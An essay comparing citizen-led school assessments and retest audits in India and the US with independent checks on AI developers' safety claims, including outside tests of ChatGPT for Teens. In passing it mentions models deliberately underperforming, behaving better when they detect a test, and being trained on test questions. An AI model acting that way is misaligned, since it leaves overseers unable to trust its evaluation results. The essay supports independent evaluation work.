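# Independent low-cost testing networks as a check on AI developers' safety claims

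## Citizen-led assessments and AI developers' safety claims

A citizen-led assessment is a survey of learning run by organisations outside government, usually by sending trained volunteers to test a sample of children at home. The method began in India in 2005 and has since spread across Asia, Africa and Latin America. Its founders suspected that many children were going to school without learning to read, and official statistics could not show it. AI developers now publish many claims about the safety of their products and also produce most of the evidence for those claims. A testing network, in which many testers in different places use the same test, sampling plan and scoring guide, might check some of these claims much as Indian volunteers checked what schoolchildren could do.

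### The Annual Status of Education Report

The Indian survey is the Annual Status of Education Report (ASER). Pratham, an Indian education charity, started it when, according to ASER Centre's *Frequently Asked Questions about ASER 2024*, government policy and statistics focused on schools, teachers and enrolment and paid very little attention to what children learned. Pratham was therefore testing most people's unexamined assumption that children in school were learning, because there was no official figure on basic reading to dispute.

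Rukmini Banerji's *The birth of ASER* describes a small study Pratham ran in November 1996 in municipal schools in Andheri, a part of Mumbai. Third and fourth graders came up one at a time to name numbers and do simple sums. Many could not manage the basics, even though almost every child in the area attended school. In 2002 everyone at Pratham dropped their usual work and took on a group of 20 to 25 children who could not read, to see how much progress the children could make in a month. Pratham needed a common way to describe each child's reading level, so it developed a short test, running from single letters to a short story, that became the core of ASER.

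Banerji also tells of a village in Sultanpur district, Uttar Pradesh, where a Pratham team asked every child to read a paragraph and do a subtraction. In one hamlet of 40 households, 70 of the 75 children went to school, but only 35 of those could read or do sums. The village head said the figures had to be wrong. He took the reading test himself, then gave it to every child he met in the village. By the tenth child, he had sat down with his head in his hands. This is one anecdote, and it comes from the survey's own director. Still, it illustrates that the official who disbelieved the result could repeat the test himself, on the spot and for free, which matters a good deal for AI.

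The first national survey ran from 11 November to 18 December 2005. India Together, an Indian news site, reported that volunteers had surveyed nearly 600,000 children in 240,000 households across 525 rural districts. Pratham set up ASER Centre as an autonomous unit in 2008 to run the survey, which reached 605 districts in 2024. The survey is called "citizen-led" partly because volunteers from local colleges, charities and other groups do the testing. The term also covers how they collect the data, which, according to the Australian Council for Educational Research's *The Annual Status of Education Report survey* (2014), involves the people of each village and gets them talking about what their children are learning.

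ASER Centre gives two reasons for testing at home. India has no complete list of its schools, since many low-cost private schools appear on no official register, and nobody can draw an unbiased sample from an incomplete list. A classroom test would also miss children who had dropped out, never enrolled or stayed away that day. The Australian researchers give the same explanation. Testing at home also keeps schools from influencing the test, though ASER Centre does not list this among its reasons. Head teachers do not pick the pupils, coach them or suggest that the weak ones stay at home. This independence from the school may be the design's most useful feature for anyone who wants to check an institution's claims about itself.

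Other countries took up the method quickly. The People's Action for Learning (PAL) Network's *Assessment for Advocacy to Transform Communities, Programmes and Policies* (2024) dates the Pakistani version to 2008. In 2009 and 2010 Twaweza, an East African organisation, brought the method to Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda under the name Uwezo, Kiswahili for "ability". Mali followed in 2011, Senegal in 2012, Mexico in 2014 and Nigeria in 2015, and then Mozambique, Bangladesh and Nepal. Each country fitted the test to its own curriculum for young children, so the results were meaningful within that country but hard to compare with results elsewhere. The organisations running these tests founded the PAL Network in 2015 to coordinate their work. The network later wrote a common arithmetic test and tried it in 13 countries in 2019.

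ASER Centre says the network had reached 17 countries by 2024. That year, the network counted 17 member organisations from 15 countries, so ASER Centre's figure may have confused organisations with countries. The network's latest survey used common tests of reading and arithmetic. DataFirst, a South African data service, records that the survey covered 89,185 children in 56,913 households between July and October 2025. DataFirst's *Building Country-Level Evidence on Foundational Learning* (2026) lists the 12 countries surveyed, including Botswana, where the survey was a school-based pilot.

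### Where developers make safety claims

A safety claim is a developer's public statement about how its AI system behaves, what the system can do or how the company protects it. AI developers publish a lot, unlike the Indian government in 2005, which published almost nothing on basic learning. Their claims appear in several kinds of document, and an outsider could check some more fully than others.

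The longest document in which a developer makes safety claims is usually the system card, issued with a new model to describe its abilities, its risks and the tests behind the decision to release it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In it, Anthropic states that Fable has extra safeguards that prevent it from performing certain tasks in risky fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The card for the next version came out in November. It appears to cover topics ranging from biological threats and hacking to influence campaigns and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that an AI system will read), judging by the chapter-by-chapter commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

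A safety framework is a company's standing policy on dangerous AI abilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body, describes the usual two stages. The developer first tests whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds protections and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses such thresholds, and eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level, given suitable tools, can find unknown weaknesses in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A developer that follows a safety framework therefore makes two separate claims, one about what the model can do and one about whether the protections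 are good enough.

Claims in product announcements are shorter and bolder. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards trigger, on average, in fewer than 5% of sessions. Only Anthropic can see all the sessions, so outsiders could at best measure the rate in their own conversations. OpenAI, in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, calls the model significantly more robust to jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safeguards) than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders with access to both models could test that claim using an agreed set of jailbreaks. Before Astra's release, OpenAI also wrote that, according to its own retrospective testing, the production safeguards it then had would have prevented an earlier incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards,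 so outsiders cannot rerun the test on the old ones.

A usage policy, such as Anthropic's, sets rules for what customers may do with the product. A rule against some use becomes a claim about the system only when the developer adds that the system refuses such requests or that the company catches the people who make them. Anthropic partly does this by including tests tied to the policy in its system card.

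### Who produces the evidence

Most of the evidence in these documents comes from the developer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that the companies largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. The results may still be accurate, but readers have few ways to tell a careful test from a flattering one, particularly since *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that system cards often omit details of method when they describe outside testing.

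*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, sorts evaluation by the tester's relation to the developer. In first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own system; in second-party evaluation, it hires or commissions someone else to do so; and in third-party evaluation, the testers are people it neither employs nor hires. According to the paper, there are far more third-party testers, and they know things the company's staff do not, have no conflict of interest, and can react fast when a problem turns up.

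Companies use the label "third party" more loosely. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) applies it to assessments in which the assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI offers all of the assessors payment, which some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. Under the definitions above, this is still second-party evaluation, or very close to it.

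In return, the assessors get access. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside teams early versions of the model, and those working on cybersecurity and biology could test it with and without its safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the working text it produces before it answers, which can reveal deliberate underperformance. True third parties seldom get this much access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside evaluators have black-box access through a programming interface, which means they can only send prompts and read replies.

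Testers with more access therefore tend to have less independence. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) treats access and independence as useful for different purposes. Privileged access lets a company examine itself thoroughly, while outside pressure comes from testers who are free to choose their own questions and describe their findings as they like. A volunteer network would be highly independent. One clause in the contract excerpts that OpenAI published is encouraging for such a network, because it exempts non-commercial research findings from confidentiality if they come from the publicly released version of a product. The restrictions are tightest for models that the public cannot yet use, which a volunteer network would not be testing.

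Evaluators need more than the absence of a contract to be independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets out three requirements: evaluators must be able to judge and publish without undue influence, run and repeat the tests themselves, and keep going over time. The paper describes a 2025 joint exercise among government AI safety institutes, in which Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Testers who supply the questions and labour do not control an evaluation if somebody else holds the accounts and computers. A volunteer network that ran on credits from the developer would have the same weakness.

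In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies with privileges like those of employees, though Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publication have already begun. From 2028, Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers' catastrophic-risk assessments. California has created an official status for independent verifiers but does not require any company to use one. Kalkar and colleagues complain that most of this effort goes into catastrophic risks and models, and very little into the products people use every day.

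### The model and the deployed system

A model is a trained network, in effect a very large file of numbers called weights. Most people use a model as part of a deployed system, which also includes instructions, filters, account settings and an interface. Two systems can therefore share a model and behave differently. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

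The safeguards can even change which model replies. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that questions on some topics would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so anyone testing Fable 5 on those topics would have been reading Opus's answers. Safeguards can also lower a model's scores. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post on the September release, cites a footnote to Anthropic's own results. According to the footnote, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1, which has identical weights, on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. By paddo's reading of the system card, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests got through on the substitute model. If that is right, a safety score for the main model alone would have missed the product's weak point.

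Kalkar and colleagues conclude that a finding should apply to a particular version of a product, in a particular setting and for a particular use, and should not automatically extend to the developer or the brand. The same model may screen job applicants in one office and draft emails in another, and only the first use may need an independent check. This approach suits a volunteer network, which can test products but has access to little else. Because each finding applies to one version, the network's results will go out of date whenever the product changes.

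### What would have to be true

The method that worked on schools could work on AI products only under several conditions. Some of the developers' claims would have to differ from what their products do by enough to matter. Some claims would also have to be simple enough for a person with no technical training to test in a few minutes, and for two strangers to score alike. Testers would need a counterpart to the list of villages, a known population of users, languages or questions from which to draw a sample, because bad replies collected by self-selected users don't show how common bad replies are. They would need to reach the same product as everyone else, without the developer banning them or the model behaving better because it had detected a test. The results would have to withstand a dispute with a company that, unlike the village head in Sultanpur, can change the product overnight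 and then truthfully report that the fault does not appear. Someone other than the developer would have to pay for the testing every year, and someone with influence over the developer would have to take notice of the results.

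## How official school results differed from independent tests

Many Indian states now test their own pupils, and American school districts were doing so decades ago, so researchers have been able to compare official results with independent ones. The most convincing comparison is a retest audit, in which independent staff give the same pupils the same questions again and check the answers against the official record. Because the questions are identical, a lower score on the retest can't be explained by a harder test.

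### The same questions a month later

Madhya Pradesh, a large and fairly poor Indian state, introduced a yearly test called Pratibha Parv ("Festival of Talent") in 2011. It covers every government-school pupil in Grades 1 to 8, nearly 7 million children in about 110,000 schools. Teachers supervise the test in their own schools and usually mark it. The results don't affect pupils' promotion or teachers' pay. The state wanted them mainly to identify the children and schools that needed help.

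The official figures indicated that the help worked, but ASER's volunteers found little improvement in reading. Officially, the average score rose from 57 out of 100 in 2012–13 to 69 in 2016–17, and the share of schools with failing grades fell from 21% to 3%. ASER found that the share of Grade 3 pupils in government schools who could read a Grade 2 text rose from 7% in 2012 to 10.2% in 2016.

In 2016–17, the state told schools to record each pupil's answer to each question, which made an audit possible. *Myths of Official Measurement* (Singh and Berg, 2024) compares the official answers of 3,435 pupils in 283 schools from January 2017 with the same pupils' answers in February, when the researchers' own staff supervised and marked the test. It uses only multiple-choice questions with one clearly correct answer, so strict marking could not explain the difference.

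In maths, the pupils got 25.1% of the questions right in the retest, 38.9 percentage points below the 64% officially recorded a month earlier. In Hindi, they got 37.9% right, 33.8 points below the official 71.7%.

The official figure was higher for every question but one. Singh (2020), an earlier paper with the same title, reports that if 80% of pupils had officially answered a maths question correctly, typically only about 30% could do so in the retest. The gap was widest for weak pupils, the group the state most wanted to find. In Hindi, it was just over 40 points for the bottom tenth, ranked by the previous year's scores, and under 15 points for the top tenth.

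Attendance is a possible weakness of the audit. Nearly all pupils turned up for the official test, but only about 53% were in school on the day of the retest. The retest was unannounced, so pupils could not have stayed away to avoid it. Pupils who attend regularly also tend to do better, so the true gap was, if anything, slightly larger.

A more serious objection is that the children may have known the answers in January but forgotten them by February, having crammed for the official test, or made less effort in a test that their teachers had not set. In Grade 8, the state used several versions of the question booklet, which made copying harder, and had another school mark the answers. Neither measure would stop pupils from forgetting material or losing interest. Yet the maths gap, about 54 points in Grade 7, was only half as large in Grade 8 in the same schools, and the Hindi gap fell from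 about 36 points to about 9. If forgetting and lower effort affected both grades equally, they can explain at most half of the Grade 7 gap in maths and a quarter of it in Hindi, and the rest must come from how schools ran and marked the test.

The researchers also sent observers to watch the official test in 51 classrooms, in schools outside the main sample. The observers saw pupils copying in 50 of the classrooms. In 20 classrooms, the teacher left for at least part of the test. Teachers who stayed often gave hints or helped children replace wrong answers with right ones. The state had appointed an outside monitor for every school, but the monitors rarely entered a classroom. The observers were in plain view, so cheating may well have been worse in classrooms without them.

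Despite the inflated scores, the official results ranked schools fairly well. Schools that ranked high in the official test tended to rank high in the retest, and their ranks changed little from year to year. Singh and Berg think this is because officials cared about scores and grades but ignored ranks, so nobody had a reason to tamper with the ranks. They suspect the ranks would also become unreliable if anything depended on them. AI developers compete on rankings, so there is less reason to expect those rankings to stay reliable.

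Teachers in Madhya Pradesh had surprisingly little to gain from inflating scores. They earned no bonus for high scores and faced no formal penalty for low ones. In interviews, however, some described informal pressure. One teacher said that if the school admitted its A-grade pupils were really at C level, there would be "someone here from the administration with a stick". Honest marking also takes work. Singh and Berg say they cannot settle the motive, but they offer a plausible explanation, that accurate low scores could get a teacher into trouble while inflated ones carried no risk. Gupta et al., who tried telephone testing as a cheaper check on Indian schools, describe the same problem as a conflict of interest, because the people who teach the children also report whether the children have learned.

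### Paper and tablets in Andhra Pradesh

The Madhya Pradesh results could reflect one badly run test, and the state is among India's weaker ones for schooling. Andhra Pradesh has a better reputation for running government programmes. In 2019, its government wanted to send parents report cards comparing local schools, and it needed test scores that schools could not easily inflate. Singh helped set up an experiment covering nearly all the schools in one district, both private and government-run.

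The researchers randomly assigned groups of neighbouring schools to one of two kinds of test. In 768 schools, staff gave Grade 4 pupils a paper test in maths, English and Telugu, the state language. The other 1,694 schools gave the same test on tablets, which a local education official brought in and took away. Each tablet displayed one question at a time, which made it harder for pupils to copy and for teachers to help them, and nobody could change an answer afterwards. The paper test also had safeguards. It came in three versions, and the schools sent the answers away for marking, much like the better-protected Grade 8 test in Madhya Pradesh.

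Pupils who took the official test on paper scored between 21 and 28 points higher than those who took it on tablets, depending on the subject. Some of that gap could have come from children's unfamiliarity with tablets, so Singh's team returned to 117 of the schools within two weeks and gave pupils from both groups a paper test under independent supervision. The official scores in the paper schools turned out to be far too high, exceeding the retest scores by 16 to 20 points. Those in the tablet schools were about right, falling 2 to 4 points below the retest scores, a difference that in most cases was too small to distinguish from chance.

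Singh also searched all the schools' answer files for signs of cheating, using a method researchers had developed in Italy. It flags a classroom where the average score is very high, scores barely vary, children choose the same answers and few leave a question blank. The method flagged 38% to 43% of classrooms in the paper group, depending on the subject, and 2% to 5% in the tablet group. In southern Italy, where cheating was common enough for economists to study it, a similar method had flagged 14% of classes in maths and 11% in language.

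This kind of screening might also flag an honest class of strong pupils, but Singh could check the method against the retest. In the schools it flagged, official scores exceeded retest scores by 17 to 21 points. In the others, the two sets of scores were close. According to *New publication*, the Stockholm School of Economics' summary of the study, such screening could monitor official results cheaply and on a large scale. An outsider could screen an AI developer's results in a similar way only if the developer released the model's individual answers behind its scores.

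The experiment complicates the case for independent testers. Government officials ran the tablet test and still got accurate results, so a better procedure was enough, although it took an independent retest to establish that. Official visits seem to have done little, since schools that inspectors visited more often inflated their scores almost as much as others. Private schools appear to have inflated their scores by 3 to 8 points more than government schools. Singh does not claim that private ownership caused this, because the two kinds of school differ in many ways. But competition for fee-paying parents did not prevent the inflation.

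### When the questions are different

A retest audit requires the official questions and a record of each pupil's answers, and outsiders often have neither. Johnson and Parrado (2021) had neither for India's National Achievement Survey (NAS), a large government test whose questions are secret. So in *Assessing the assessments*, they compared NAS results with those from ASER and the India Human Development Survey (IHDS), a household study that used ASER's reading test.

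| | NAS | ASER | IHDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year used | 2017 | 2018 | 2011–12 |
| Setting | School | Home | Household survey |
| Testers | Trainee government teachers and state officials | Partner organisations and volunteers | Full-time survey staff |
| Test | Written, secret questions | Spoken, one child at a time | Same as ASER |
| Children in the full survey | 2.2 million | About 320,000 | 11,693 |

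The surveys cover different populations, so Johnson and Parrado limited each one to rural children in or around Grade 3, nearly all of them in government schools. They looked only at reading. NAS was designed to measure reading at Grade 3 level and the other two at Grade 2 level, so fewer children should have passed NAS. But its state averages were much higher than those of ASER and IHDS, which were close to each other.

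NAS also ranked the states very differently from ASER and IHDS. A correlation of 1 means that the state averages in two surveys rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no relationship. ASER and IHDS had a correlation of 0.62, even though they were about six years apart. NAS had a correlation of 0.19 with ASER and −0.03 with IHDS. Richer states tended to do better in ASER (a correlation of 0.41), as one would expect, but barely did so in NAS (0.05).

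A difference in the reading skills tested is unlikely to explain why NAS and ASER results disagree. Johnson and Parrado point out that ASER's own reading and arithmetic results have a correlation of 0.82 across states. Two decent tests of basic reading should agree at least as well as a reading test and an arithmetic test, but the correlation between NAS and ASER reading results is only 0.19.

They also considered whether weak pupils had been away on the day of the test. They used parents' reports of how often children missed school to recalculate the IHDS averages as if frequent absentees had been less likely to take part, and the averages barely changed. Ordinary truancy is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this check can't rule out that teachers told particular children to stay at home.

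The evidence against NAS is still weaker than the evidence against Pratibha Parv. Without the questions, no one can say how many points of the difference are inflation, and nobody watched the classrooms. ASER is also an imperfect measure, since its results fluctuate from year to year. Johnson and Parrado can show that two surveys roughly agree, while the official one differs from both and from what the states' incomes would predict. That is good reason to distrust the official survey, as they do, but it doesn't show what went wrong.

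Johnson and Parrado note that the government recruited NAS testers from people training at its district teacher-training institutes, partly to avoid a conflict of interest. In many districts, those institutes are also ASER's local partners, so the two surveys drew testers from some of the same institutions and still got very different results. The paper does not test why, but the difference may have more to do with where the testing happens and who is in charge of it than with who asks the questions. If so, recruiting independent volunteers would not be enough to make a test of AI products independent.

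The ranking of states is also puzzling because it did not hold up, even though the ranking of schools in Madhya Pradesh did. Gupta et al. point out that the survey has high stakes for state governments, and India's federal think tank uses it in an index that compares them. This fits the suspicion that rankings become unreliable once they have consequences, but another possible explanation is that some states ran the test more carefully than others.

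### A programme that succeeded on paper

Karthik Muralidharan and Abhijeet Singh first used the independent tests in Madhya Pradesh to evaluate Shaala Siddhi, a programme to improve management in nearly 25,000 of the state's schools. The tests were used as an audit only later. Schools with failing grades in the official test should have had priority for such programmes, but by 2016–17 the official results showed hardly any.

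Singh and Berg write that the programme was a success on paper and the government expanded it across the country, although the experiment showed no improvement in any outcome. They blame a school system that rewards officials for complying with instructions and judges a programme by the paperwork it produces. They see Pratibha Parv as another success on paper. Millions of children took the test every year, and the federal think tank named it a national best practice.

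Shaala Siddhi could look successful without anyone falsifying a score. A record can accurately show that a school has completed its assessment and written an improvement plan, and readers may still take it as evidence that the school has improved. An audit of the paperwork would find no errors, so only a separate measurement of what children had learned could show whether the school had improved.

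### Fifty states above average

In the 1980s, John Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, uncovered a similar problem with test scores in American schools. He noticed that the state's third graders had scored at the 65th percentile on a national test, well above the 50th percentile that supposedly marked the average. Yet West Virginia had the country's second-lowest income per head and third-lowest college entrance scores. In *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools*, Cannell (1987) asks which state was below average if West Virginia was above it.

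With a small citizens' group called Friends for Education, Cannell wrote to education officials in all 50 states. Every state replied, seven of them after a second letter. All 32 states that tested young children statewide had scores above the national norm. In the other 18, the group telephoned the largest school districts, and most of those were above the norm too. Of the 3,503 districts whose results the group collected, 82% were above the norm. The survey tested no children and needed only letters and phone calls. Education Week (1987) reported that it was thought to be the first of its kind.

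The scores were possible because the tests compared pupils with an earlier sample of children, called the norm group, rather than with one another. Publishers used the norm group's results as the standard for up to a decade. If children improve in that time, every state can truthfully report that it is above the norm. But schools told parents that their children were above the national average. When the group asked 180 districts whether they were above the "national average", only three pointed out that the comparison was with a norm group.

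Education Week (1988) reported that test publishers and a number of researchers argued at a meeting in the federal Education Department that the norms had simply gone out of date because children were learning more. Cannell pointed out that states using three newly updated tests had scored above the norm in the first year. He thought that the norm groups had included more children with special needs than schools later tested, and had not practised for the test as later pupils did. Schools also used the same questions year after year. When Washington, D.C., replaced a 17-year-old test with a newer edition in 1986, its elementary scores fell by 20 percentile points.

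Cannell was a campaigner, and some of the report's claims go beyond its evidence. For example, the figure of 90% of districts above the norm is partly extrapolated from a survey of Michigan. But specialists soon confirmed the main finding. *Comparing State and District Test Results to National Norms* (Linn, Graue and Sanders, 1990) was a systematic follow-up. According to Shepard, in *Will National Tests Improve Student Learning?*, it concluded that the scores states and districts reported were rising faster than was justified by results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a separate federal test with secure questions. Shepard and several colleagues then gave pupils in one large district an unfamiliar test of the same material. In the preliminary results, the pupils knew far less reading and maths than their usual scores suggested.

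Experts agreed that scores were inflated but disagreed about why. Shepard believes that outright cheating was a small part of the cause. Teachers gave children a lot of practice with the exact kinds of question on the test, and children who learn a skill this way often fail when the question looks slightly different. Phelps argues in *The Source of Lake Wobegon* that researchers such as Shepard ignored the evidence of cheating. Districts bought the tests, kept them, gave them without outside supervision and sometimes marked them. Phelps blames this lax security, and complains that the case for Shepard's view relies heavily on one unnamed district and unnamed tests.

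They also disagree about whether the tests had high stakes, largely because they define stakes differently. Shepard counts newspaper coverage as a stake. Phelps counts only consequences set out in law or regulations, and by that standard all but one of the tests in Cannell's survey had low stakes. Either way, most of these districts inflated their scores without any law rewarding them for it. The wish to avoid embarrassment and get good press seems to have been enough, which is consistent with what the teachers in Madhya Pradesh said 30 years later.

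### Which causes could apply to AI developers

*Assessments and Accountability (Condensed version)* (Linn, 2001) lists four things that can raise scores even if children have learned no more: outdated norms, reused questions, excluding some pupils and teaching to the test. The Indian studies add altering answers and counting activity rather than learning. Only some of these causes have a likely counterpart in AI.

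A developer could have a model practise for a well-known safety test by training it on very similar material, or the test questions could get into the training data by accident after someone posted them online. The model would then handle those questions well but do worse when a user asked for the same thing in other words. The score would be misleading even though nobody had lied about it. Volunteers could check for this as Shepard's group did, by asking unfamiliar questions about the same subject.

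AI tests can leave out relevant cases, just as schools left out pupils. A developer might test mainly in English, or use short conversations when problems tend to arise in long ones. A safety score for Fable 5 alone would leave out the replies that came from its substitute, Claude Opus 4.8. Testers have to measure each time whether such gaps matter. In Johnson and Parrado's check, giving frequent absentees less weight barely changed the averages.

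AI safety claims can have a narrower version of the problem with outdated comparisons. Suppose a developer reports that its new model resists attacks better than the old one, and tests both with attacks that were already well known when it trained the new model. The new model has an advantage much like that of pupils who had practised questions the norm group had never seen. The result could be correct and still be weak evidence of how well the model resists attacks that people are using now. But many safety claims involve no comparison, so an old norm group can't make them wrong. Anthropic's 5% figure for how often its safeguards trigger is one example, though it could be wrong for other reasons.

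The lesson of Shaala Siddhi probably applies to AI more widely than any of these. Developers can accurately report how many tests they ran, how many outside experts they consulted and whether they followed their own safety framework, even if their product gives dangerous answers. An outside auditor who checks only whether the company followed its procedures will miss those answers, just as a check of the schools' paperwork would have missed the problem there. Volunteers who test the product itself measure the outcome, and for this purpose their lack of access to the company's files hardly matters.

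Altered answers are the least likely to carry over to AI testing, at least in the form they took in India. In Madhya Pradesh, a great many teachers and pupils inflated the results by each cheating a little in unsupervised rooms. A developer's tests run on computers that can record every reply, and a small number of employees would have to falsify the records knowingly. Developers do make legitimate choices that can also inflate a result, such as how to score a borderline reply, which settings to use and which results to publish, but there is no reason to expect anything like the 39-point gap in Madhya Pradesh. The school studies can help identify where to look for inflation in AI results, but they can't be used to predict how much there is.

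The school comparisons also don't settle how incentives will affect developers. Teachers inflated scores with almost nothing to gain, whereas a developer's product launch may depend on the result. OpenAI says it never ties assessors' pay to their findings, but this offers little reassurance, since teachers' pay wasn't tied to test scores either. On the other hand, teachers risked little if caught, while a company that relies on its customers' trust may have a lot to lose, but only if someone can check its claims.

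A proper retest audit of an AI product would need the developer's original questions, scoring rules and settings, as well as the same version of the product. A tester who had them would have some advantages over Singh and Berg, since an AI system can answer the same question a thousand times and is never absent. Where a developer keeps its questions private, volunteers will have to write their own, and will face the same difficulty as Johnson and Parrado did with NAS. If their results differ greatly from the developer's, they will have to show that their own test wasn't simply harder.

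## What outside tests of AI products have found

Outsiders have repeated some of the tests that AI developers report and checked some of the promises they make about their products. Their results have largely matched the reported scores, but they have found the promises less reliable. Claims about dangerous abilities are harder to check because the public version of a product usually refuses to answer the relevant questions.

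### Scores on a public science test

Developers often report results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The questions are public, so anyone with access to a model can repeat the test. Such a repeat is the closest thing in AI to the retest in Madhya Pradesh. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, repeated the test on eight models, each from a different developer. The newest were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

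Epoch's scores were never more than 2.8 percentage points from those the developers had reported or endorsed. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch got 84.5%. The widest gap was for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with 69.8% from Meta and 67% from Epoch. DeepSeek's R1 did very slightly better in Epoch's run than in DeepSeek's own. Mistral had published no score for its model, so Epoch compared its result with another evaluator's figure that Mistral had endorsed, and Epoch's result was higher.

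Epoch concludes that systematic overstatement is rare, but its comparison could miss a small amount. Epoch's results have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of two to three points, so a developer would have had to add roughly four to six points to a single model's score before the difference stood out. Inflation on the scale found in Madhya Pradesh would have been obvious. Six of the seven scores that came from developers were a little higher than Epoch's, but the average difference across all seven was about one point, which could easily be chance. Matching scores also don't rule out that a model was trained on the GPQA questions, since that would raise both scores.

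GPQA also measures a model's knowledge of science, not its safety. A model can get 85% of the questions right and still give a child terrible advice. If the results are relevant to safety claims at all, it is because the developers knew that outsiders could rerun the test within days. This may partly explain why their figures were accurate, but few safety claims are that easy to check.

### OpenAI's promises to parents

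On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version of its chatbot for users aged 13 to 17. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) made several promises that an outsider could check. Reminders would steer teenagers who wanted their homework done for them towards Study Mode, in which ChatGPT asks guiding questions instead of giving the answer. Parents could set Study Hours, during which Study Mode would be on by default. Parents with accounts linked to their child's would get safety notifications "in limited high-risk situations", now including eating disorders. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

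Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group that rates media and technology for families, was already testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts when OpenAI announced the new features. It could therefore repeat the same prompts on the same kinds of account after the features arrived. Its report *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from July and early August and half from late August and September. The group points out that ChatGPT for Teens is a collection of settings, instructions, filters and interface features, not a separate model. OpenAI switches these on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to teenagers. Testing only the underlying model would have missed nearly everything OpenAI was promising.

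The mental-health part of the test had the most careful scoring. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 prompts and decided in advance that 201 called for a crisis resource, so a poor reply could not influence whether a prompt was judged serious. Testers then recorded whether each reply named a crisis hotline, referred the teenager to a specific medical or mental-health professional, pointed to a general medical resource, or encouraged them to talk to a trusted adult. A separate panel of four specialists judged the quality of the replies.

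Common Sense Media did not calculate how often its scorers agreed with one another. This hardly matters for whether a reply contains a hotline, since two people will seldom disagree about that, but it matters much more for whether ChatGPT talks like a friend.

### What held and what failed

Several protections worked. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, before and after the launch. It generally did not give methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. The clinicians judged that much of what it told teenagers in a crisis was sound, and in some areas better than in the summer. Its advice on friendships, family conflict and puberty was mostly suitable for the age group.

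It was less reliable at sending teenagers to someone who could help. The table shows what share of replies to the 201 serious prompts contained each kind of help.

| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| General medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the above | 77% | 74% |
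| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The new version missed more than one in four of the referrals it should have made, which is the group's headline finding, but the old version missed almost as many. The share of needed referrals that ChatGPT made fell from 77% to 74%, a difference of about six replies out of 201, which could be chance. The number of replies naming a hotline fell by about 20, which is harder to explain by chance, and the change varied widely by topic. The share naming a hotline dropped from 63% to 3% on depression but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. Changes that large look more like a difference in how the system handles particular topics than random variation. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, although the psychiatrists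 judged that none of the prompts needed one.

Common Sense cannot say that the teen features caused these changes because, as the group acknowledges, OpenAI may have altered the underlying model between the two rounds of testing. The second round still shows what the product did in September.

Common Sense Media also set the standard itself. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* requires products to detect at least 95% of clear disclosures of a crisis, on the grounds that a single miss can be fatal. On suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT provided some resource 88% of the time in both rounds, so it failed. The 95% minimum may well be right for a product used by so many children, but OpenAI had not promised to meet it. The 88% score is therefore evidence about the product's safety and doesn't show that OpenAI said anything untrue.

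The homework reminders come closer to a broken promise. Common Sense Media gave two accounts 40 assignments each and asked ChatGPT to complete them. With Study Mode off, the reminder appeared in 91% of the runs, so it recognised most attempts to get homework done. But ChatGPT still did the homework in all 80 runs, up from about 80% of runs before the launch. An auditor who only checked whether OpenAI had built the feature would have passed it, even though ChatGPT now did the homework more often. The improvement plans in Madhya Pradesh would have passed a similar check.

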